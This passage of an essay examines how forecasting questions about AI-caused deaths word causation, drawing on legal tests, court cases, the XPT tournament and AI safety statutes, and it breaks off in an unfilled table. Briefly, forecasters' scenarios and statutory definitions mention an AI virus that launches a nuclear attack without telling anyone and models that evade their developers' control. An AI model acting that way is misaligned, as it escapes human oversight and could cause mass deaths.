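# When a forecasting question counts a death as caused by AI: but-for, substantial-contribution and proximate-cause wording

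## What a forecasting question must settle before it can count deaths caused by AI

People answer a forecasting question with the probability of a future event, and somebody later records whether the event happened. Researchers and forecasting websites now publish many such questions about artificial intelligence, and some are about how likely AI is to cause the deaths of a thousand people, a tenth of humanity, or everyone by a certain date. The answers depend on what the question writer means by "cause". Courts have long had to decide what that word means, and forecasting questions also use three of their tests (but-for, substantial contribution and proximate cause), either explicitly or by implication.

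A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A man with some training in biology asks an AI model for help making a pathogen, follows its advice, and succeeds. He works in a rented laboratory where nobody has checked the air filters for two years. The pathogen escapes by accident, and 2,000 people die.

People can agree on every fact of this case and still disagree about whether AI caused those deaths. One reader will say it did, because without the advice there would have been no pathogen. Another will blame the man, who chose to make it, and a third will blame the laboratory, because the advice would have hurt nobody if the filters had worked. A Yes/No forecasting question has to settle this disagreement in advance, because someone must eventually enter Yes or No, and a forecaster who gives the event a 5% chance two years earlier needs to know how such a case would be counted.

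### How a question works

The clearest published rules for writing these questions come from Metaculus, a website where anyone with an account can make forecasts. Its "community prediction" is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones and leaves out bots by default. Nonprofits and government agencies sponsor tournaments on the site when they want forecasts to inform a decision.

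A Metaculus question opens with a headline, the line most people see. Below it are some background, the resolution criteria (the conditions for a Yes), and often fine print for details that would clutter the criteria. The text also sets a deadline for the event. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the criteria should leave little room for discretion, and the writer should think of borderline cases and rule on them in advance. If the background conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. Under Metaculus' *Question checklist*, moderators also check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria do. This check is hard to pass for questions about AI deaths, because a definition of "cause" usually doesn't fit in a headline.

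Some proposed questions have a headline but no resolution criteria. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), for example, has a link to a news story instead.

A question's resolution is the final ruling on it. Only Metaculus administrators can make that ruling, except on a few especially important questions, for which the site names a Resolution Council of one or more people whose judgement is final. Besides Yes and No, administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question isn't. A bare "Will AI cause 1,000 deaths?" would probably be annulled in the pathogen case, since everyone would know what had happened but the wording would give no way to classify it. Annulment would leave years of forecasts unscored.

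Question writers can catch this problem early with a thought experiment that Metaculus credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They ask whether a clairvoyant who can see the future could say definitively whether the criteria were met. Even if she saw the whole outbreak, including the man typing his prompts, she would still need to know what the question writer meant by "cause".

A question that counted only deaths for which a death certificate names an AI system would be precise and easy to resolve, but it would miss nearly everything that worries people about AI. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such questions "misaligned" because their wording departs from their intent. A writer who tightens the wording of "cause" can easily end up with a misaligned question.

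### What a forecaster stands to lose

Unclear wording also costs forecasters points. Scores on the site start from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened:

score = ln(p)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores below 0. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example using a rescaled score, in which a 50% forecast earns 0 points and a perfect one earns 100. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and forecasts 80% gets 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28 points. If she exaggerates to 90%, the two scores become 85 and −232, and her expected score drops to about 22.

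That works as long as everyone is forecasting the same event. Suppose two forecasters both see a 10% chance of an accident like the pathogen case before the deadline, and almost no chance of any other AI disaster. One thinks such an accident would count and enters 10%. The other thinks it wouldn't and enters 0.1%, the lowest figure the site accepts. If the accident happens and the administrators rule Yes, the scores are −2.3 and −6.9 respectively; if they rule No, the scores are −0.11 and −0.001. The scores differ only because the forecasters read one verb differently. The community prediction suffers too, because it becomes a median of answers to two different questions. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract for much this reason, since people who read the terms carefully should expect the same thing.

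Questions about the year 2100 are a worse problem because no ruling will come in time to reward the forecasters. If the question is about human extinction, nobody would be alive to be rewarded for a correct Yes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They would split forecasters with strong records into separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions. In their experiment, which used questions that could be resolved, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on the real outcome.

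However, reciprocal scoring doesn't clear up an ambiguous "cause". A forecaster who expects the other group to read the word loosely gets closer to that group's median by reading it loosely too, whatever the question writer meant.

### The tournament behind many of the numbers

The largest use of reciprocal scoring on questions about AI and death was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held it from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 forecasters were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had earned that label by making very accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics.

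The forecasters worked alone first, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They had to explain their numbers throughout. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and that the specialists stayed more pessimistic, above all about AI.

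In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that the FRI team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier writing, he says, used "AI risk" for anything from people finding AI annoying to AI wiping out humanity. The XPT's forecasters received about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe, so that any disagreement would be about the same event.

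The XPT was meant to give other people numbers to start from. Karger complains that in policy debates, including congressional hearings, everyone assumes the risk is big enough to matter and hardly anyone states a figure. Readers can now say how much more or less worried they are than the superforecasters. Researchers also use the forecasts in their own calculations. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers and treats the forecasts as his "gold standard" for the chance of a biological catastrophe, though he notes that they could well be wrong. The full XPT report runs to about 800 pages, and a researcher who takes a probability from it can easily leave out the definitions it depends on.

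No one can yet use results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, and the next batch is due in 2030. On those 38, accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk a person saw by 2100. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, giving a 2.3% and an 8.6% chance respectively that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem. So if two published forecasts of AI deaths differ because the forecasters meant different things by "cause", someone will have to read the questions to find that out, because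 outcomes won't reveal it.

### Four parts of a question about deaths

A reader who does that will find four separate conditions, often squeezed into a sentence or two.

The causal clause is the wording that specifies what link between AI and a death is enough for the death to count. It may be a single verb or a long paragraph.

Exclusions remove events that already satisfy the causal clause. A question writer might exclude deaths that a human intended, deaths that followed from somebody's negligence, or any case where the AI system worked as designed. The invented outbreak would still count under an exclusion for intended deaths, because the man never meant to release anything. If he instead carried the pathogen into a railway station and opened the vial, the same exclusion would remove all 2,000 deaths, although the AI gave exactly the same help. An exclusion for negligence would remove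 the original version, because of the filters. In neither case would a No mean that AI didn't cause the deaths. Forecasters can therefore give very different probabilities for two questions with identical causal clauses because the exclusions differ.

The question must also set a death threshold and a period in which the deaths must occur. Two thousand deaths would meet a threshold of 1,000 but fall far short of the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, which was the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. If 900 people die before the deadline and 1,100 after it, a question about 1,000 deaths by that date resolves No, even if AI caused every death.

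Finally, the question must set a standard of proof, which is how sure the person resolving it must be, and on what evidence. Suppose a fire destroys the man's computer and the AI company has deleted its logs. The advice may have been decisive, but nobody can show it, and the question may well resolve No or Ambiguous. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. Under its guidelines, the site also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, as tracing an outbreak back to a chat log would, unless the question is important enough to justify the work.

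The causal clause is the subject here, and the other three parts matter mainly because they can hide its effect or pass for it. Three tests from law cover most of what question writers seem to have in mind:

- Under the **but-for test**, AI caused a death if the death would not have happened without the AI.
- Under the **substantial-contribution test**, AI caused a death if it played a large enough part in it, even alongside other causes.
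- Under a **proximate-cause test**, AI caused a death if it was close enough to the death, by directness or foreseeability, for us to treat it as responsible.

The but-for test is the hardest of the three for Tetlock's clairvoyant to apply, although it looks the most factual. Besides seeing the outbreak, she has to know what the man would have done if he had never had the model. He might have given up, or found the same steps in a library a month later. Karger and colleagues met the same problem in their work on reciprocal scoring, where they wanted forecasts of what a policy would change, and observed that questions about causal impact can rarely be resolved objectively. The other two tests depend less on a counterfactual, but they require whoever resolves the question to decide how large a contribution must be, or how close a cause must be, to count.

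## The three legal tests and where they disagree

Courts in English-speaking countries usually deal with causation in two steps. They first decide whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, normally with the but-for test. If it was, they decide whether it was close enough to the harm to count as its legal or proximate cause. Courts added the substantial-contribution test to the first step for cases where the but-for test gives an answer that hardly anyone accepts, but they have since applied it well beyond those cases.

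### The but-for test

A simple example is the 1968 English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*. Three night watchmen came to a London hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and told the nurse to send them home. One of them, William Barnett, died a few hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent, but also found that Barnett would have died even with prompt care, because staff could not have identified the poison and given an antidote in time. The negligence therefore did not cause the death, and his widow lost her claim.

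The judge compared what happened with a world in which the doctor did his job, rather than one with no hospital. A but-for test always needs an alternative to compare against, and in court that alternative is what would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise American common law for judges, describes a factual cause as a necessary condition for the outcome, and any outcome has many necessary conditions.

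A forecasting question about AI has no defendant, so its writer has to say whether the but-for test removes one answer from one model, the model itself, or the whole technology. If someone would have gotten the same answer from another model, the first model was not a but-for cause of what he did, although AI in general may have been.

The date of death also matters, because everyone dies eventually. If prompt care would have kept Barnett alive for another month, the neglect would have been a but-for cause of his death that morning.

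The US Supreme Court decided a harder case in 2014. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, smoked marijuana, injected stolen oxycodone, and then injected heroin that he and his wife had bought from Marcus Burrage. He was dead by the next morning. Federal law sets a 20-year minimum sentence for a dealer when death "results from" use of the drug he sold. A toxicologist and a state medical examiner both testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say whether he would have lived without it. The medical examiner said only that his death would have been "very less likely." The trial judge told the jurors that a "contributing cause" was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

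The Supreme Court reversed that conviction. Justice Scalia (2014), in *Burrage v. United States*, wrote for the Court that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and that courts read "because of", "based on" and "by reason of" the same way. He gave the example of a baseball team that wins 1–0 on its first batter's home run. Everyone would agree that the win resulted from the home run, even though it also resulted from good pitching, but hardly anyone would say so if the team had won 5–2.

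A but-for cause can be small and can act together with other causes. A dose of poison that kills a man with several diseases is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it. In Banka's case, nobody could show that he would have lived without the heroin.

The government had argued that the ordinary rule works poorly for drug deaths, because at least 46% of fatal overdoses in 2010 involved more than one drug. It wanted a drug to count as a cause if the drug contributed to a mixture that was itself a but-for cause of death. Scalia replied that this rule, taken literally, would cover any contribution, however small. He added that when the government's lawyers tried to exclude trivial contributions, they could not specify how large a contribution had to be. He also pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" but had not done so.

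It is less clear how much this changed in practice. Weinstein (2019), in *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution*, argues that the ruling failed to narrow the reach of the 20-year minimum, even though but-for is a narrower standard than some lower courts had used before. If that is right, a stricter causal clause may not lead to fewer findings of causation.

### Substantial contribution

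The but-for test fails when another cause would have produced the same harm by itself. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a Minnesota case from 1920, a railway company's fire joined another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) explains that the railway was not a but-for cause because the other fire would have done all the damage by itself. The court held the railway responsible anyway. Otherwise, if two careless people had started the two fires, each could point to the other's fire, and neither would count as a cause of the damage.

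This is overdetermination, and the phrase "substantial factor" became the usual way to explain why both fires count. The Second Restatement of Torts (1965) used the phrase fairly narrowly. It kept the but-for test as part of legal cause, with an exception for forces that were each enough to cause the harm. Lowenstein Sandler's *Putting the But For Back into Concurrent Causation* describes the same narrow sense, in which one of several causes is a substantial factor if it alone would have been sufficient.

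Judges and juries then used "substantial factor" for other things. The Petrie-Flom Center credits the torts scholar Anthony Sebok with documenting how the two-fires case was confused with lawsuits over toxic substances, where plaintiffs argue that one exposure among many was a "substantial factor" in their illness. Each fire was known to be sufficient to cause the harm, but in a toxic exposure case often nobody knows whether the defendant's product contributed to the illness at all.

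The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its Third Restatement, published in 2010, because the phrase had proved confusing. Some courts used it to let plaintiffs win without showing a but-for cause, and others used it to reject but-for causes they thought too small. It also mixed the factual question of causation with the question of how far responsibility should extend. The Third Restatement makes the but-for test the general rule and covers multiple sufficient causes in a separate section, § 27. According to Sebok (2024), § 27 firmly adopts the *Anderson* approach. It also applies when the competing cause is innocent, such as a fire started by lightning, so a defendant can't avoid liability just by pointing to a natural cause.

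The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) followed the Institute in *Doull v. Foster*, a malpractice case against a nurse practitioner. The judges called the substantial factor test "unnecessarily confusing" and stopped using it, even for cases with multiple sufficient causes. They thought the but-for test would work in most cases, including those with several alleged causes, because a harm can have more than one but-for cause.

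Philosophers of law have a more exact way to handle the two fires. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and later Richard Wright, count a condition as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that would together bring about the result, but would not do so without it. Lawyers call this the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The railway's fire, the wind and the dry grass are enough to burn the property even without the other fire, but the wind and the grass alone are not, so the railway's fire is a cause. By the same reasoning, the other fire is also a cause.

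The NESS test also handles an illustration from the Third Restatement in which three people lean on a parked car at the edge of a cliff and it rolls over. Any two of them could have moved the car, but no one could have moved it alone. None of the three is therefore a but-for cause, but each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. This case fits many disasters with a crowd of contributors, including AI, better than the two fires do. However, the NESS test sets no minimum size for a contribution, so it leaves open Scalia's question about how much is enough.

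English courts use "material contribution" instead, and a small contribution can be enough. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker got a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from a hammer, for which his employer was not at fault. The rest came from grinding machines whose dust extraction the employer had neglected. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinding machines, but the House of Lords found for him because that dust had contributed materially to his disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was too trivial to matter legally. In *Fairchild* (2002), which involved a cancer caused by asbestos, the Lords went further. They let workers sue employers who had materially increased their risk, because science could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer.

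American judges have not agreed on how much an act must contribute to a death to count as a cause. Scalia compared two decisions. In a Texas case of 1893, an act that "contributed materially" was a cause even if other acts would have produced the death without it. A later Arkansas decision refused to find causation where the other causes were clearly sufficient and the defendant's act clearly was not. A forecaster could therefore read "AI materially contributed" as requiring either slightly more than no contribution or a fairly large one.

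### Proximate cause

Nearly every event is a but-for cause of something terrible. If a murderer's grandmother had never been born, his victim would be alive. Courts use proximate cause to limit which but-for causes count, and over the past century they have moved between two ideas of where to set that limit.

One way to judge proximate cause is by directness. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workmen let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have expected a fire, but the English Court of Appeal held the charterers liable because the fire was a direct result of the plank's fall. The other way is by foreseeability, which replaced directness in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour, the oil caught fire, and a wharf burned. The ship's charterers were not liable for the fire because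 they could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Most American courts now also use foreseeability, and they generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened.

The choice between directness and foreseeability matters a good deal for AI. An AI system that controls machinery and kills people through a fault nobody imagined is a direct cause of the deaths, but perhaps not a foreseeable one. A model that helps a poisoner is a less direct cause, but people have been predicting that kind of misuse for years.

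The poisoner's act is an intervening act. Under the directness approach, a later event breaks the chain of causation if it is independent of the earlier act and is either a voluntary human act or an abnormal natural event. Suppose a man wounds somebody badly, and lightning strikes the victim on the way to the ambulance. The attack is a but-for cause of the lightning injury, since the victim would otherwise have been elsewhere, but courts won't hold the attacker liable for that injury. They would hold him liable for harm from the incoming tide if he had left the victim unconscious on a beach, because tides are predictable. Hart and Honoré gave special weight to deliberate human acts, which they thought people naturally treat as the cause in place of whatever came before.

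In *March v Stramare* (1991), the High Court of Australia held a truck driver partly responsible for a crash even though the driver who hit his truck was drunk and plainly careless. The truck driver had parked along the middle of a road at about one in the morning to unload, with his hazard lights on, and Mr March drove into the truck. A lower appeal court had treated the crash as March's doing alone, but the High Court restored the trial judge's split of responsibility, 70% to March and 30% to the truck driver. A truck in the middle of the road is dangerous because inattentive drivers may hit it, so March's carelessness could hardly break the chain of causation. Most of the judges also thought that the but-for test could not settle causation without some common sense and value judgement. Justice McHugh preferred to keep but-for as the test of causation and to treat any further limit openly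 as policy.

The American Law Institute's position is now close to McHugh's. Its Third Restatement renamed proximate cause "scope of liability" because the doctrine isn't really about causation. Under its rule, a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. If a father hands his child a loaded gun and she drops it on somebody's foot, he isn't liable for the broken toe, because giving her the gun was wrongful due to the risk that it would go off. The rule is neat but awkward to borrow for a forecasting question, because nobody has done anything wrong yet and "AI" isn't conduct.

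The choice between "a proximate cause" and "the proximate cause" can decide a case. A death can have several proximate causes, so under "a proximate cause" both an AI model and a human killer can count. "The proximate cause" suggests that there is only one. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled on this wording in *Robinson v. City of Detroit* (2000), which concerned injuries from police chases. State law protected officers unless their gross negligence was "the proximate cause" of an injury. The court took this to mean the single most immediate and direct cause, which was the fleeing driver, so the officers were not liable. In an earlier case the same court had read "the" as if it were "a". Under the *Robinson* reading, an AI model that advised a human killer would almost never count, because the killer's act would be the more direct cause.

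### How the tests overlap

A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant was both a factual cause and a legal cause of the harm. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a standard instruction for Massachusetts juries, quotes *Doull* for this rule. A proximate cause is therefore normally also a but-for cause. The exception is overdetermination. If either of two fires would have caused the harm alone, neither is a but-for cause, but a court that accepts each as a factual cause can also call either one proximate.

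Substantial contribution cuts across the but-for test. It takes in overdetermined deaths, which the but-for test leaves out, and it leaves out deaths in which AI was necessary but played a trivial part, which the but-for test takes in. Here is how some of the cases above come out:

| Possible cause | But-for? | Substantial contribution? | A proximate cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of a man already dying of arsenic | No | No | No |
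| One of two fires, each enough to do the damage | No | Yes | Only if the court waives the but-for test |
| Heroin in a mixed overdose | Not proved | Probably | Not proved |
| A truck in the middle of the road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wound, before lightning strikes the victim | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The birth of a murderer's grandmother | Yes | No | No |

A plain "contributed to", with no minimum size, is the widest wording of all. It covers every but-for cause and every substantial one. If P, B, S and C stand for the sets of deaths that count under proximate cause, but-for cause, substantial contribution and any contribution, then, leaving aside the exception for overdetermination:

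P ⊆ B ⊆ C, and S ⊆ C

Suppose several questions ask whether AI will cause at least 1,000 deaths by the same date and differ only in the causal clause. A forecaster who gives the proximate-cause version a higher probability than the but-for version has made a mistake, because every outcome that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For the same reason, it is a mistake to give the but-for version a higher probability than the "contributed to" version.

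The but-for count can be higher or lower than the substantial-contribution count. Suppose AI had some part in 1,400 deaths. In 600 its part was necessary and important, in 300 it was necessary but trivial, and in 500 it was important but something else would have killed the same people anyway. The but-for count is 900 and the substantial-contribution count is 1,100, so only the second passes the threshold. If the 300 and the 500 were swapped, only the but-for count would pass. A forecaster can reasonably give either question the higher probability, depending on which of the last two kinds of death she expects to be more common.

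Lawyers mix the tests. Burrage's lawyers asked the trial judge to define proximate cause as something that played a substantial part in the death, that had the death as a direct result or reasonably probable consequence, and without which the death would not have occurred. This definition is narrower than any one of the three tests because a death has to pass all of them.

### When only the statistics are known

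Sometimes the total number of deaths has risen, but nobody can trace any particular death to AI. Courts face this problem with diseases that have a natural background rate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* keeps the requirement of factual causation unchanged in its comment on such cases, and the difficulty is proving that the substance caused the particular plaintiff's disease.

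Let p be the risk of death in some period without AI, and suppose AI multiplies it by R. The risk becomes Rp, of which p was there already, so the share of deaths due to AI is:

(Rp − p) / Rp = (R − 1) / R

If we can't tell the victims apart, that share is also the chance that any given death is due to AI. Take a population in which 2,000 people would have died without it:

| R | Deaths with AI | Extra deaths | Chance a given death is due to AI | Deaths that pass "more likely than not" |
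|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 1,000 | one third | 0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | one half | 0 |
| 2.1 | 4,200 | 2,200 | about 52% | 4,200 |

American civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Applied to each death separately, that standard counts no deaths unless R is above 2, because at exactly 2 the evidence is evenly balanced. If R is just above 2, every death counts, including those of about 2,000 people who would have died anyway.

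That all-or-nothing jump is tolerable in a lawsuit with one plaintiff, but it makes little sense for a question about totals. If R = 1.5 and there were 3,000 deaths, AI added 1,000 of them, so a question with a threshold of 1,000 could fairly resolve Yes. Someone who judged the same deaths one at a time would count none of them. A question writer who expects statistical evidence should say whether to estimate the total or judge each death separately.

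Scalia used the same figure of 1.5 in *Burrage* when he asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or only 15% or 5%. By the formula, a 50% increase means a one-in-three chance that the drug made the difference, which is below the civil standard and far below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The formula rests on assumptions that may fail for AI. R has to measure the effect of AI alone, not of other changes in the same years. The person who died has to be typical of the group. AI must not have prevented some deaths while causing others, because R measures only the net effect. If AI causes 1,000 deaths in a population and prevents 1,000 others, R is 1 and the formula gives zero. AI also must not have hastened deaths that would have occurred in the same period anyway, because those don't raise the total. In these last two cases, the formula understates the share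 of deaths due to AI.

Some American courts have required plaintiffs to show a doubled risk. The American Law Institute has urged caution about taking scientific principles out of context and turning them into bright-line legal rules.

### How AI statutes word the link

Legislators have recently had to write their own causal clauses about AI and mass deaths. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws on the most powerful models. These laws are mainly about transparency and reporting, but each needs a definition of the catastrophes developers should watch for.

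*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same causal phrase.

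The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE Act, 2025) initially defined a "critical harm" as one that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. If a person inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. This test combined substantial contribution with foreseeability, and it would have excluded misuse that was foreseeable but unlikely.

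Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that removed that wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they align the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with California's act and take effect on January 1, 2027. The New York act now uses "materially contribute" and a threshold of more than 50 people, and it no longer includes the rule about intervening humans. A developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the law Illinois enacted, still uses "materially enabled."

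The change probably loosened the test. Enabling something means making it possible, which sounds close to but-for causation, whereas a contribution need not be necessary. But neither California's law nor New York's defines "materially contribute", and American cases don't agree on how large a contribution must be. The definition still includes foreseeability, but it now describes the risk a developer should manage in advance rather than providing a test for classifying deaths afterward.

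Both laws bring back part of the but-for test through an exclusion. They don't count a risk from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from another source. This is easier to check than a real counterfactual, because nobody has to work out whether the user would have found the other source. It can also lead to a different result than the but-for test. If a would-be poisoner could have found the recipe in a library but would never have looked, the model's help was a but-for cause, but the exclusion still applies.

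The same two laws use other verbs to describe the incidents that developers must report. These include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that "results in" death or injury, and loss of control "causing" death or injury. A federal court following *Burrage* would start from the but-for test when reading the theft provision. A California court might not, since Scalia cites a 2010 California Supreme Court decision among those accepting a "substantial" or "contributing" factor.

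A summary can easily lose these distinctions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a model that could "contribute to" 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, omitting "materially", and lists the casualties and the three kinds of model behaviour as if any one of them were enough. It also describes New York's original "probable consequence" standard as narrower than California's. That was correct for harms that a human inflicted, but the "probable consequence" clause didn't apply to a model acting alone. Anyone adapting the statutory definition for a forecasting question about deaths would need to work from the full text and remove the serious injuries and property damage.

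## How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up studies worded causation

The XPT had two questions about AI and mass death, each with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The threshold for catastrophe was more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and the threshold for extinction was fewer than 5,000 people left alive. FRI also wrote dozens of new questions for two smaller studies on AI risk. One tested a way of generating forecasting questions, and the other examined why people disagreed so much about the risk. The causal wording differs between studies, and sometimes between one line of an appendix and the next.

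### The tournament's AI questions

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, quotes the headline of the extinction question, which was how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. For the catastrophe question, Hadshar gives the threshold but not the wording. The full resolution details, in the appendix to FRI's 2023 report on the tournament, may well include a causal test, since the forecasters received about three pages of definitions.

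The headline alone tells a reader which verb was used, but not whether AI had to be a necessary cause, a large one or a close one, whether a human decision to use AI as a weapon would break the causal link, or who would decide these questions. FRI's other studies use several different tests, so inferring the missing details from them would be guesswork.

The words "or reduce" are also ambiguous. Suppose a nuclear war unrelated to AI leaves 50,000 people alive, and an AI system then kills 46,000 of them. AI has reduced the population below 5,000 and is a but-for cause of humanity's crossing that line, but it killed only a tiny fraction of the people who died. A forecaster would count this if they took the question to be about the final drop, but probably not if they took it to be about the whole fall from eight billion.

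After the tournament, FRI asked the forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any work a human can) had arrived by 2070, and to give "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 and by 2200. This question has no causal clause, so extinction caused by an asteroid would count. Hadshar still labels the answers "AI Extinction risk" and reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts when they assumed AGI. Their median for 2100 was 1%, the same as their median for extinction from all causes without that assumption. Some of the increase, and conceivably most of it, could come from the missing causal clause.

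### One event under two headings

Besides AI, the tournament asked about nuclear weapons, pathogens, and dangers that humans don't create, such as asteroids. The nuclear questions used the same two thresholds as the AI questions. The nuclear and pathogen headings describe what kills people, whereas the AI heading describes something that may have led to it. If an AI system starts a nuclear war, the resulting deaths fit both the AI and nuclear headings.

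Forecasters had such events in mind when they answered the AI questions. Hadshar quotes from the teams' write-ups of their main arguments. One team imagined a military program that builds a self-improving computer virus and trains it to launch a nuclear attack on an enemy. After passing its test, the virus decides to prove itself by launching a real attack without telling anybody. Another team thought nuclear war was becoming more likely because armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it. A third cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose.

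These cases differ considerably under the legal tests. The virus launches the missiles itself, so it is a direct cause of the deaths, and also a but-for cause if the war would not have happened without it. If bad AI advice leads a president to order a strike, the order is an intervening act, and under a strict reading of "the proximate cause" the president caused the war. The team that raised strategic planning gave it as a reason for a higher AI forecast, so at least some forecasters read "cause" broadly enough to include it.

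The overlap with pathogens is more complicated, because FRI divided the pathogen questions in several ways. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the main tournament asked about genetically engineered and non-engineered pathogens killing more than 1% of the population within five years. FRI put the catastrophe and extinction versions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written explanations, because it worried that discussion might generate dangerous information. Suppose someone builds a virus with an AI model's help and it kills 12% of humanity. That would count as an engineered-pathogen catastrophe regardless of the AI's role, and also as an AI catastrophe if AI "caused" it.

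Other questions separated bioweapon attacks by states from those by "non-state actors", which FRI defined as individuals, groups or organisations without a direct official tie to a recognised government. A pathogen that an AI system releases deliberately may fit neither category. Williams suggests this gap might explain why biology specialists saw much more danger from engineered pathogens overall than superforecasters did, even though the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and bioweapon attacks.

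So an event could count under two headings, or not count under a heading where readers would expect it. A rule assigning each event to a single heading would prevent double counting, but neither Hadshar's summary nor Williams's includes one. The totals don't show whether forecasters counted events twice. FRI asked about total catastrophic risk separately rather than adding up the individual risks. The superforecasters' medians for the individual risks by 2100 sum to about 8%, and their median for the total was 9.05%. Double counting would push the sum above the total, but medians need not add up, and the total also covers dangers that have no heading.

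Forecasters who wanted a base rate for bioweapon attacks had to decide whether to count the siege of Caffa in 1346, which some people believe brought plague to Europe. As Williams notes, this would make the siege an act of biological warfare that killed many millions, though several sources doubt that it mattered much to the Black Death. If plague would have reached Europe at about the same time anyway, the siege was not a but-for cause of the epidemic, but a forecaster who counts any contribution could still include it. The number of past bioweapon attacks that killed over 100,000 people is therefore zero or one, depending on the test.

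### Several tests in one appendix

FRI's most varied collection of causal clauses is in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which future events would change their mind about the chance of AI-caused extinction, and wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how far each one would move their extinction forecast.

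A footnote defines the main question as whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, "with AI being a proximate cause of such reduction". The abstract omits the legal term "proximate cause" and describes the same question as whether AI "will cause human extinction by 2100".

The article "a" allows both an AI model and the person who misused it to qualify as proximate causes. But the footnote doesn't specify whether "proximate" means direct or foreseeable, and legal cases support both readings. If a cult kills everyone with a virus that an AI model helped to design, one superforecaster could count the deaths because they were foreseeable, while another could exclude them because the model's role was indirect.

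The indicator questions use other wording. The codes in this table are FRI's own.

| Question | Deaths required | Link between AI and the harm | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
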